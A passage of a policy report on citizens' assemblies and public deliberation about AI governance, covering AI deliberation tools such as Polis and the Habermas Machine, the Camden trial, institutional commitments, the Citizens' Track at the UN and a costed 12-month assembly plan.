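Community assemblies are the most prone to group polarisation, because anyone can come and neighbours or colleagues often think alike. Software engineers meeting in Bangalore and illustrators meeting in London could each become more certain of their existing views. Organisers could ask each group to answer the other's strongest argument before it reports its conclusions.

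### Confident speakers

Choosing participants by lottery does not give them equal influence, because deliberation can favour people who are used to speaking in public. A lawyer can make a weak argument sound good, while a cleaner with first-hand experience of automated scheduling may say nothing.

The evidence from Dallas addresses only part of this criticism. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, and this held for both parties. But that gives little indication of whether other participants dominated. The sample consisted of registered voters, so it excluded undocumented immigrants, who had a great deal at stake in one of the five subjects. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, though, and described their experiences in the discussion, which shows that people can contribute through personal stories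 as well as formal arguments.

Moderators can have everyone write down a view before anyone speaks, then go round the table so that each person gets a turn. Splitting the group into pairs for ten minutes helps people who dislike addressing twelve strangers. Organisers can test afterwards whether this worked by checking if opinions regularly moved towards those of the members who spoke most. If they did, the result would reflect the speakers' skill as well as the arguments. Dividing 520 members into groups of 13 would give 40 groups, which is enough for this test.

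### Reporting disagreement

A divided group can still tell a government a lot, as long as its report shows the division. Reporting an average is the easiest way to hide it. On a scale from 0 to 10, an average of 5 could mean that everyone is undecided or that half want a ban and half want no limits.

Suppose an assembly of 100 ends with 46 members who would never allow superintelligence, 39 who would allow it after outside testing, 4 who would allow it now and 11 who don't know. Its report should give all four numbers, with reasons written by members of each group, and list the points on which people on different sides agreed. If 88 of the 100 want companies to report serious accidents within a day, a government can act on that while the debate over superintelligence continues. Organisers should hold a separate vote on each such point. Otherwise members may have to reject a rule they support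 because it is tied to one they oppose, as happened in the cloning talks.

Members can also say what would change their minds. Some of the 46 might accept development if testers could reliably detect deception, while others object on religious grounds and would not accept it whatever the tests showed. A government that knows how many belong to each group can judge how much better safety research would reduce opposition.

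## Using AI to translate, moderate and summarise

An assembly of 100 can vote on every proposal and record its members' reasons. If organisers add local meetings and an online platform, they may receive thousands of comments in dozens of languages, too many for a small team to read. Software can sort and summarise them. Newer tools also translate, moderate discussions and argue on a participant's behalf.

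### Polis: agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform where participants write short statements about a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They do not discuss the statements, so Polis resembles a survey in which respondents write the questions.

The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then places people who voted alike close together on a map and divides participants into groups based only on their votes, not on age or party. Finally, it looks for statements that people in every group are likely to approve, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls "group informed consensus".

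Statements can be scored as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, by multiplying the groups' estimated shares of agreement. If *a* of the *v* people who voted in a group agreed, a cautious estimate is (*a* + 1)/(*v* + 2). The extra numbers matter when there are few votes. For example, one "agree" from a single voter gives 67% rather than 100%. With two groups of 100, the scores look like this:

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Score |
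|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 70 | 70% | 0.48 |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Third | 95 | 60 | 77.5% | 0.56 |

The first statement scores higher than the second, although both have equal support overall. The third scores higher still, although group B supports it less than it supports the first. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus by a statement's lowest support in any group, which would rank the first statement highest. Both rules are reasonable, so organisers should choose one and publish it before they see the votes. Multiplied scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 70% support in each of five groups would score about 0.17, so organisers can't compare scores from consultations with different numbers of groups.

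A statement can score highly without being useful. "AI should be safe" would probably score highly almost everywhere, but it wouldn't help a government decide how long to delay a new model. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) therefore recommends looking for approval on the issues that matter most in the discussion. Organisers could ask participants to mark the statements they care about.

Polis can also identify disagreements for a meeting to discuss. The Taiwanese project vTaiwan used it this way for AI governance, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). This is probably the better use of Polis for a worldwide assembly, whose members have little time together.

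### The Habermas Machine

Polis can rank only the statements that people submit. The Habermas Machine, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes new ones. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

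1. Each participant spent five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, used these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the drafts that participants would see.
5. Participants ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
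6. The models produced new drafts that took account of the criticisms. Participants ranked these too, then chose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule has to work even when several drafts say nearly the same thing. Suppose three of five people want a compromise, but the model has worded it in three ways and each supporter prefers a different version. The other two people prefer draft B. If only first choices counted, B would win with two votes. The Schulze method, one of the rules that avoid this problem, compares the drafts in pairs, so it would choose a version of the compromise if all three supporters ranked every version above B.

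The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to write group statements, with a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs who could not revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements, but participants still agreed with the machine's more after an adjustment for length.

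Groups became less divided too. Tessler and colleagues subtracted the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split four to one would score 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Groups also converged when the human mediator had written the better statement, so mediation itself may matter more than whether an AI does it.

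The last experiment was a virtual assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions, without hearing from experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

These results are dated because the machine used Chinchilla, a much older model than today's. The groups had at most five members, so the claim that the method could work for hundreds of people is still theoretical. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators.

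More recent work has focused on whether such a system is fair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the rule for combining preferences determines how much minorities count. Suppose five people rate one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and all rate another draft 6. A rule that maximises the average picks the first draft, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Ratings also let people gain influence by exaggerating, which is one reason to use rankings. The choice of rule is political, so the assembly's members should make it, not the software's developers.

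Critics also question whether deliberation should aim for agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas did not want deliberation structured towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar objection in 2024, saying that a group statement can describe several opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. That is possible, but they trained the machine to maximise approval, and vague wording is an easy way to get it. Organisers could ask for a second statement that describes the most important remaining disagreement.

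Participants in these experiments wrote to a machine instead of speaking to one another. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* responds that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants using their method may lose the chance to build such relationships.

### The Camden trial

The London borough of Camden tested several tools in a discussion of adult social care, the support that older, ill or disabled people need in daily life. The think tank Demos led the trial, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. More than 1,200 residents first said online what would matter most to them if they needed care. Organisers then invited 50 of them by lottery to an online panel, and 41 took part. More than 550 residents commented on the panel's early findings, and 30 panel members returned to write the conclusions.

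Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes how each tool performed.

| Tool | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remesh | Collect residents' priorities and predict how they would vote on one another's | The council did not use the predictions, because the provider had not resolved its technical queries |
| PSi | Hold audio-only group discussions and votes with fewer facilitators | The council found it unfit for its purpose, and staff still had to help |
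| KnowMore | Answer members' questions from a fixed set of trusted documents | Very few members used it |
| Zoom | Hold briefings and discussions by video | The council used only Zoom for the panel's final sessions |

In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, written during the trial, one of the organisers says that panel members bonded. Starting with cameras on was crucial because members could then remember one another's faces when they moved to audio-only rooms. Several would have preferred to see each other throughout.

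The audio rooms mostly had no facilitator, and the software prompted members who hadn't spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Depending on the session, 83–93% of members felt they had opportunities to share their ideas, but one member noticed that two others hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Some members found discussions of 10 to 15 minutes too long, a complaint the organiser says is rare with a trained facilitator.

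Using PSi also encouraged the organisers to cover too much. Members had to rank 71 ideas in four rounds of ten minutes, which would have allowed about 34 seconds per idea if everyone had discussed them all. Each member discussed only some of the ideas, and the council concluded that the ranking lacked depth. The council had more confidence in an earlier ranking of ten priorities.

Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) attributes much of the turnout of 1,200 people to outreach and trusted local groups, rather than to the technology alone. The delivery budget was only £31,500, but that excluded staff costs. The council still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person, although some residents said they could take part only because the panel was online.

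On a Stanford platform, software moderates group discussions held over video. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes its use in deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, with materials in five languages. The software managed the speaking queue in groups of 8–10, encouraged quiet members and intervened if someone was rude. A human moderated the sessions with experts. The platform is a better starting point for a worldwide assembly than audio-only rooms, though organisers should keep facilitators on call for groups that fall silent.

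### AI agents that represent people

An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) notes this limit and presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Its authors all have ties to Google DeepMind. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person about a policy question, then joins a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI drafts a policy and revises it after every round.

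Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, using agents that represented invented people. The groups agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. To create real conflict, the researchers then had agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways to protect privacy. They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched that person's preferred split. If someone wanted a split of 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

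In 5,947 such discussions, invented people gained influence by telling their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. If real agents worked the same way, a participant's influence would depend partly on which company's model represented her.

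746 Americans tried three processes, each on a different AI safety topic, and rated them from 1 to 10. On average, they gave 7.6 to speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, which matches the results of a questionnaire people completed after each process. On the 10-point scale, agents closed only about half the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points), and in ratings taken during the discussions they closed 40%. People considered agents about as fair as speaking for themselves, but one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

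None of the 746 participants discussed the topic with another human, so the study can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. It also measured whether people liked the process, not whether it produced better policies. Participants changed their own budgets after agents represented them, but slightly less than when they spoke for themselves. Assembly members can change their minds as they listen to one another, whereas an agent can only predict how the person it represents would have responded.

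Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential company information. That might partly answer Jason Wolfe's complaint that people don't know what AI companies are training. But a participant could not see what her agent had learned, so she would have to trust both the agent and the company that supplied the information.

Simulations without any real participants are weaker evidence still. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. It also shows that the comparison with human groups depends heavily on definitions, since the rate of full consensus among the same 100 human groups ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how the researchers counted inactive members and final answers. Organisers can use simulated participants to rehearse a session or find confusing questions, but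 they should never report the results as public opinion.

### Checking the tools

Camden acknowledged limits in its tools' translation features, and a worldwide assembly would need many more languages. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports that workshops for a European project identified support for multiple languages as a requirement, since the EU alone has 24 official ones. Small translation errors can change a proposal. A French speaker who asks for "contrôle" of AI may want inspections, because the word often means checking, but an English reader who sees "control" may think she wants the power to shut it down.

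Before the first session, bilingual people who do not work for the supplier could check 50 translated statements in each language and count the errors that change the meaning. If they find one error in Spanish and nine in Bengali, the organisers should hire human translators for Bengali.

**Lost minority views.** The Habermas Machine did well on one measure of whether minority views are kept. Where group members disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of the group. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the measure only covers how far a statement leans towards yes or no. If one person opposes AI carers on religious grounds and another because she fears for her job, a summary could record their opposition but leave out one of the reasons.

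Two people could check a summary of 10,000 comments by reading 200 at random, listing every reason they find and seeing which ones are missing from the summary. A reason that 50 people gave would have about a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.995^200). Organisers should therefore also ask participants with unusual views whether they can find their reasons in the draft summary.

An AI system that drafts group statements could also sway participants' opinions. In the virtual assembly, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted group statements caused this, but an exercise with 200 people could miss a small effect. An earlier trial, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), is mildly reassuring. Its AI assistant suggested ways to reword messages in online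 arguments, which improved the conversations without changing participants' policy positions on average. However, the assistant was not drafting a joint statement.

Organisers can assign groups at random to human mediators or to one of two AI models, and give every group the same briefing. If groups with one model end up much keener on AI than the others, the organisers should report the difference and stop using that model.

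**Dependence on AI companies.** Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and Google's charitable arm funded the Camden trial, although the trial did not use Google's technology. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to contribute to decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) found that these projects shared mostly unstated assumptions, and it encourages forms of participation from outside the industry. The conflict of interest is worst when a company's model summarises calls to restrict that company.

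Organisers could run the same comments through models from two rival companies and a third that runs on their own computers, then have people compare the summaries with the original comments. Before signing a contract, they should also make sure they can export the data and repeat the analysis without the supplier. Camden could do without Remesh's predictions because its staff could analyse 2,235 priorities themselves, but organisers with a million comments would need a second tool ready.

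## Getting results acted on and judging whether it worked

Even a well-chosen, well-informed assembly changes nothing unless somebody with power responds to it. Before the first session, organisers therefore need to agree with an institution on what it will do with the recommendations.

### What an institution can promise

The weakest commitment an institution can make is to accept advice, which leaves it free not to act on the report. The Swiss assembly on AI lacked even this commitment because no authority had asked for its views.

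A duty to reply in public by a fixed date is stronger. The British Parliament already uses this rule for its committees. When its Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government had two months to respond. Although the committee consists of politicians, a government could give an assembly the same right to a reply. A minister could still reject every recommendation, but she would have to do so in writing, and opponents could attack her reasons.

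An institution can also offer a place on an agenda, such as Mulki Devi's speaking slot in Glasgow. A slot like this gets attention but obliges nobody to act. It is more useful if it comes while negotiators are still changing the text, and if someone in the room has to respond.

The strongest promise a government can make is to be bound by the result. Governments can seldom make this promise legally binding, because parliaments rarely give their powers to a group chosen by lottery. South Korea's president made it as a political commitment when he said he would respect the reactor panel's recommendation.

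DemocracyNext objects to a global assembly because there is "no public authority with teeth" at that level. This is a decisive objection to a binding world assembly on AI, but a weaker one to a duty for governments to reply to recommendations, since any government can explain in public what it will do about them. Such a duty is probably the most that organisers of a global deliberation can win at present.

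### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed scale, the Democracy Levels, which describes how much of a decision a company or government has handed to a democratic process. The scale is inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

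| Level | Who decides on the persuasion rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | The public process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them through a procedure it fixed in advance |
| 3 | The public process writes the rules and the company cannot veto them, unless they prove unworkable |
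| 4 | As at level 3, but a new process starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the planned release of a model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution moved the company from level 0 towards level 1. Ovadya and colleagues think it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set the rules for editing and accepting statements beforehand. They also report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. This is a small result, but few public exercises on AI have produced one as definite.

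A process can have a high level of power without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, has level 4 power over those posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Members of Meta's Community Forums were meant to be representative but could only advise.

On this scale, a government that must answer every recommendation by a set date is at level 1, the same level as one that never reads the report, because both remain free to decide whether to follow the recommendations. Organisers who use the levels should record separately whether anyone has promised to reply.

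Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend rushing to the top level of shared power. If panel members are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding promise commits the authority to a bad decision. An authority can limit that danger by binding itself on one narrow subject for a fixed time. For example, a company might let a panel decide for two years whether its chatbot may imitate dead relatives. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power where a decision affects outsiders who cannot opt out, and they give the safety standards for releasing a more capable model as an example. Companies have so far avoided asking the public about such decisions.

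### Ireland and France

Ireland's parliament set up its 2016 assembly with 99 citizens and a judge as chair, and undertook to respond to each recommendation. In 2017 members recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Their recommendations were not binding, but a cross-party committee of politicians had to consider them. Changing the constitution required a referendum, so the final decision belonged to voters, and about 66% of them approved the change in May 2018.

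Ireland might have voted on abortion without an assembly, because campaigners had demanded the change for years. The assembly probably made the referendum easier for politicians to call by showing that ordinary people who heard both sides would support wider access than many in parliament had expected.

French President Emmanuel Macron promised the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention on Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, that he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. The members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and ministers and parliament weakened others. As a result, many members felt that he had broken his word.

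How many proposals France adopted depends on how weakened ones are counted. Members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Ministers and campaigners can therefore disagree about whether that proposal was adopted. Suppose a government adopts 10 of 100 proposals in full, 40 in a weaker form and 50 not at all. Its success rate is 50% if weakened proposals count, 10% if they do not and 30% if each counts as half.

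France's experience shows the risk of promising to adopt a long list of proposals before anyone has seen it. Whoever commissions a deliberation should promise less and say exactly what they are promising, including who will judge whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted. Asking about one subject, as Ireland did on abortion, also helps, because with a list as long as France's 149 proposals, ministers can quietly drop some while celebrating others.

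### The Citizens' Track

The most developed plan for connecting public deliberation on AI to international bodies is the Citizens' Track on AI Governance. Its white paper, the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), came out on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the UN Global Dialogue. The paper lists authors from the university, Connected by Data, Iswe and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The university, the Swiss foreign ministry, the organisation AI Collaborative and PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI, provided the first funding.

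Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the case for involving the people AI affects. Rules made without them will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash. Evidence about AI's effects also tends to arrive late and leave out much of the world, and local meetings could supply some of what is missing. The Track would take the meetings' findings to global forums and bring back the response. It aims to make AI and policies better match what people value, enable communities to make their own decisions about AI, and strengthen accountability, partly through local audits of AI systems.

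The white paper asks three groups to act:

- Leaders of international AI institutions should create docking points, where they hear and consider evidence from public deliberations.
- Funders should pay for community assemblies and for the staff and systems that link them to global bodies, including deliberation across borders.
- Practitioners should produce good shared materials and help to run the assemblies.

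The evidence for this approach, which Davies calls "clear", does show that ordinary people can take part in technical global discussions, as they did in the 2021 Global Assembly. His further claim that participation cuts through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock" goes well beyond the evidence, because neither the 2021 assembly nor the AI panels held so far have broken a deadlock between governments.

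Before the first UN session, the Track's organisers used Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to ask the co-chairs that the Dialogue name questions that need wide public debate and invite assemblies around the world to report back in 2027. They wanted the UN's scientific panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes, and affected communities to help check whether governments keep their commitments. They also wanted later sessions to let a transnational assembly contribute to the agenda and speak in the main programme, and somebody to track how public input shaped the discussion and tell participants. On 31 July the Citizens' Track on AI followed this with recommendations for the next Dialogue, which it presented as practical steps to support such a track.

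The request for feedback is the best of these, because it would take little effort to meet and people who sent in comments had no way to see what became of them. But the submission did not ask for a deadline for replies. The Dialogue could not impose much in any case. MAP-AI, a network that works for wider participation in AI governance, describes it as a place for discussion and voluntary commitments. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) want the Dialogue to appoint named stewards for a few subjects, report on a regular cycle and open a formal route for outside evidence. Stewards would particularly help the organisers of an assembly, who would then know whom to ask for a reply.

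The submission's strongest example comes from British schools. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a discussion of generative AI that teachers could run in their own classrooms, and more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. Many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies reports that the project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools, but his organisation worked on the project, so an outside check would be useful. The department that commissioned the discussion was also responsible for the standards, an arrangement the Belgian and Swiss panels lacked.

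### From a village hall to the UN

The organisers hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the 2027 Dialogue. Davies's *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* distinguishes three formats. A community conversation lasts up to three hours and is open to whoever turns up. A community assembly lasts one or two days and has 15 to 50 people, invited with diversity in mind. A citizens' assembly lasts 30 to 40 hours.

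He tried a very short conversation with 31 people at a Women's Institute meeting in an English village. They chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, watched a demonstration and talked at their tables about work, education and other subjects. They were meant to finish by discussing and voting on messages to decision-makers, but the hour ran out. Fifteen people handed in a card. One participant told him afterwards that he had presented AI too positively, and some felt that the table discussion pushed them to engage with AI when they might have wanted to refuse it.

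Davies is frank about this, and the trial is a good reason not to overstate what short meetings produce. In an hour, people can raise questions and worries that a longer assembly could take up, but they cannot weigh proposals. If the Track tells the UN in May that 300 groups have taken part, it should also say how many met for an hour and how many for two days.

Progress on the preparations has been mixed. According to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), the plan in March was to have a position paper by July and a case book of existing projects, and both appeared on time. About 30 organisations support the Track, mainly campaign groups, universities and non-profits, but none is a government or large AI company. Connected by Data (2026) was designing a "delivery unit" to run the work and looking for a legal home and funding for it.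 In September the organisers held workshops on materials for community assemblies, and CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that they would write the toolkit in October. Even if groups could start using it in December, holding 200 assemblies by the end of April would mean 40 a month, which is a lot for a project that had no dedicated budget in July.

### Working inside institutions and pressing from outside

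The Track mostly tries to get citizens into official meetings. This lets organisers learn which decisions are open and speak to the people making them. But the institution usually influences the question citizens discuss, and it can use their presence to look receptive without changing anything.

An assembly that stays outside official processes can choose its own question and publish an answer that embarrasses its host country, but it depends on others to make governments listen. The 2021 Global Assembly had this freedom but few allies to press governments on its behalf.

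Organisers and campaigners could divide the work of a deliberation on AI, as scientists and campaigners did before the 1963 test ban. The body that runs the assembly should stay neutral and publish the results, including minority views. If it campaigns itself, opponents will reasonably suspect that it wanted the result from the start. Unions, churches, consumer groups and members of parliament can instead campaign for the recommendations they support and ask ministers why they have not replied. Organisers should tell these groups about the assembly months beforehand.

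### One assembly or a permanent one

A one-off assembly usually disbands before the institution replies, so nobody has the job of pointing out an evasive reply. A permanent body can call the minister back to explain. It can also remove the institution's power to decide when the public gets a say, which is the step from level 3 to level 4 in the Democracy Levels framework.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* treats the Paris Citizens' Assembly as proof that citizens' assemblies can become permanent. Paris is a favourable case, however, because one city council can receive the proposals, vote on them and fund the assembly every year. A permanent world assembly on AI would have no equivalent of that council, and it could become dependent on whichever foundation or government funded it.

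The cautious way forward is to hold one assembly, then bring its members back to judge the replies it receives. Funders have a good reason to make the assembly permanent if several governments have answered seriously. If none has, a permanent assembly would probably just produce more unanswered reports.

### Measures of success

Organisers tend to report how many people took part, because that is easy to count. The University of Sheffield reports that the Citizens' Track's case book covers more than 80 projects with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. A total like this can count someone who filled in a short form the same as someone who deliberated for 68 hours. A better record includes how the organisers chose participants, how long each one took part and who dropped out.

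Learning is harder to measure. At the village meeting, most people guessed that ChatGPT had come out in 2015 or earlier, when it actually came out in November 2022. A quiz would show that they now know the date, but not that they can judge a policy better. Evaluators could ask members before and after the assembly to state the best argument against their own view, and have the answers marked by someone who doesn't know which came first. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) calls such abilities one of the most important and most overlooked benefits of assemblies. That may be right, but a commissioner could praise how much members learned as an excuse for ignoring what they recommended, so the evaluation should cover learning separately from what happened to the recommendations.

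Changes in average opinion can mislead evaluators, because a large shift may come from slanted speakers. The average can also hide a lot of movement, since it stays the same if 20 members turn against a ban and 20 others come round to it. Evaluators need each member's answers from before and after the deliberation, and those of a control group.

The most useful measure for a global assembly is the share of its recommendations that received a proper reply. A proper reply accepts, changes or rejects a particular recommendation and gives a reason, so a letter of thanks does not count. Governments can still score 100% by accepting what they had already planned and giving the same explanation for rejecting everything else.

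The last test is whether anyone can trace a decision back to the deliberation. MIT Media Lab's *VoiceTrace* project responds to the complaint that people who give their views to a city or school district see a summary and then a decision, but not how the two are connected. It is developing a system that lets them check the connection. Such a record would reveal when a summary left people out, but not whether a minister who quotes an assembly had already made her decision. To test for this, evaluators can ask officials to write down what they expect to decide before the first session, and keep the statement sealed until the end. An official might understate her plans to make the assembly look influential, so evaluators should compare her statement with earlier drafts and speeches.

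### A 12-month plan

An independent organisation that started work in December 2026 could not finish an assembly before the UN Dialogue meets on 3 and 4 May 2027, but the talks among governments that follow would be a better target. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's new co-chairs have to lead these talks on "common understandings on priority areas". The talks will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Citizens could therefore comment while governments are still negotiating a text.

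The assembly would have 100 members and one narrow question: "What, if anything, should AI companies have to tell other countries about a serious accident, and how soon?" The United States and China already want a line to warn each other of such accidents, so there is some hope of progress. At least three governments, from more than one geopolitical camp, would promise to respond publicly to each recommendation by 31 August and say whether they will argue for it in the talks.

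| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Ask governments for the promise, ask the co-chairs which text will be open and when, and draw 100 locations by lottery |
| January 2027 | Agree the question with the governments and test it on people who disagree about AI. First stopping point on 31 January |
| February | Hire local hosts, appoint evaluators and form a committee to choose witnesses |
| March | Recruit candidates, draw the members and translate the booklet. Second stopping point on 31 March |
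| April | Survey members and a control group, then hold four meetings to learn about the subject |
| May | Let members question officials at the Dialogue by video, and hold five more meetings |
| June | Hold the last five meetings, vote by secret ballot and publish the results |
| July | Help members present the results to negotiators, and to politicians and journalists at home |
| August | Collect the replies by 31 August and publish them beside the recommendations |
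| September | Compare the text that governments adopt with the draft from before the vote |
| October | Hold two more meetings, at which members judge the replies |
| November | Publish the evaluation and decide whether to continue. Third stopping point |

The tight schedule leaves about four months between drawing locations and the first meeting, roughly what the food and climate assembly took. If the co-chairs want to settle their text before July, the organisers should publish a first set of recommendations in May.

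The prices in this budget are assumptions, and real quotes could differ a lot. Each of the 16 meetings lasts three hours, for a total of 48 hours.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | 100 people × 48 hours × $15 | $72,000 |
| Local hosts | 100 × $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Interpreters | 30 languages × 48 hours × $100, with hosts covering gaps | $144,000 |
| Written translation | 30 languages × 20,000 words × $0.15 | $90,000 |
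| Facilitators and note-takers | 20 groups × 2 people × 96 hours, including preparation, × $40 | $153,600 |
| Staff | 3 people for 2 months, then 8 for 10 months, at $6,500 a month | $559,000 |
| Independent evaluation | Fixed sum | $100,000 |
| Technology, experts and travel | Fixed sum | $120,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | $153,860 |
| Total | | $1,692,460 |

That is about $16,900 per member, compared with roughly $10,000 in earlier global pilots. The difference would pay for professional interpreters, an evaluation and staff who spend the year talking to governments. Community assemblies would need separate funding.

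If fewer than three governments have signed the promise by 31 January, the organisers should stop, say publicly who declined and return the rest of the money. By then they would have spent about $50,000, or 3% of the budget, mostly on three people's salaries. Going ahead and hoping that someone will listen later would repeat the mistake of 2021.

By 31 March they would have spent about $450,000. They should check again that the promises still hold and that negotiators have not already settled the text. If the promises no longer hold or the text is settled, they should postpone the sessions, pay the hosts for their work and look for another institution, such as the Swiss summit if its date allows.

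Once members have started meeting, the organisers should no longer decide alone whether to stop. If the governments withdraw in May, the organisers should tell members that week, let them vote on whether to finish, and pay them in full either way. In November, funders should look at the governments' replies before the attendance figures. If no government gave a reason for accepting or rejecting anything, funders should not pay for a second world assembly on the same terms, but offer the money to a city or national parliament that will put its promise in writing.
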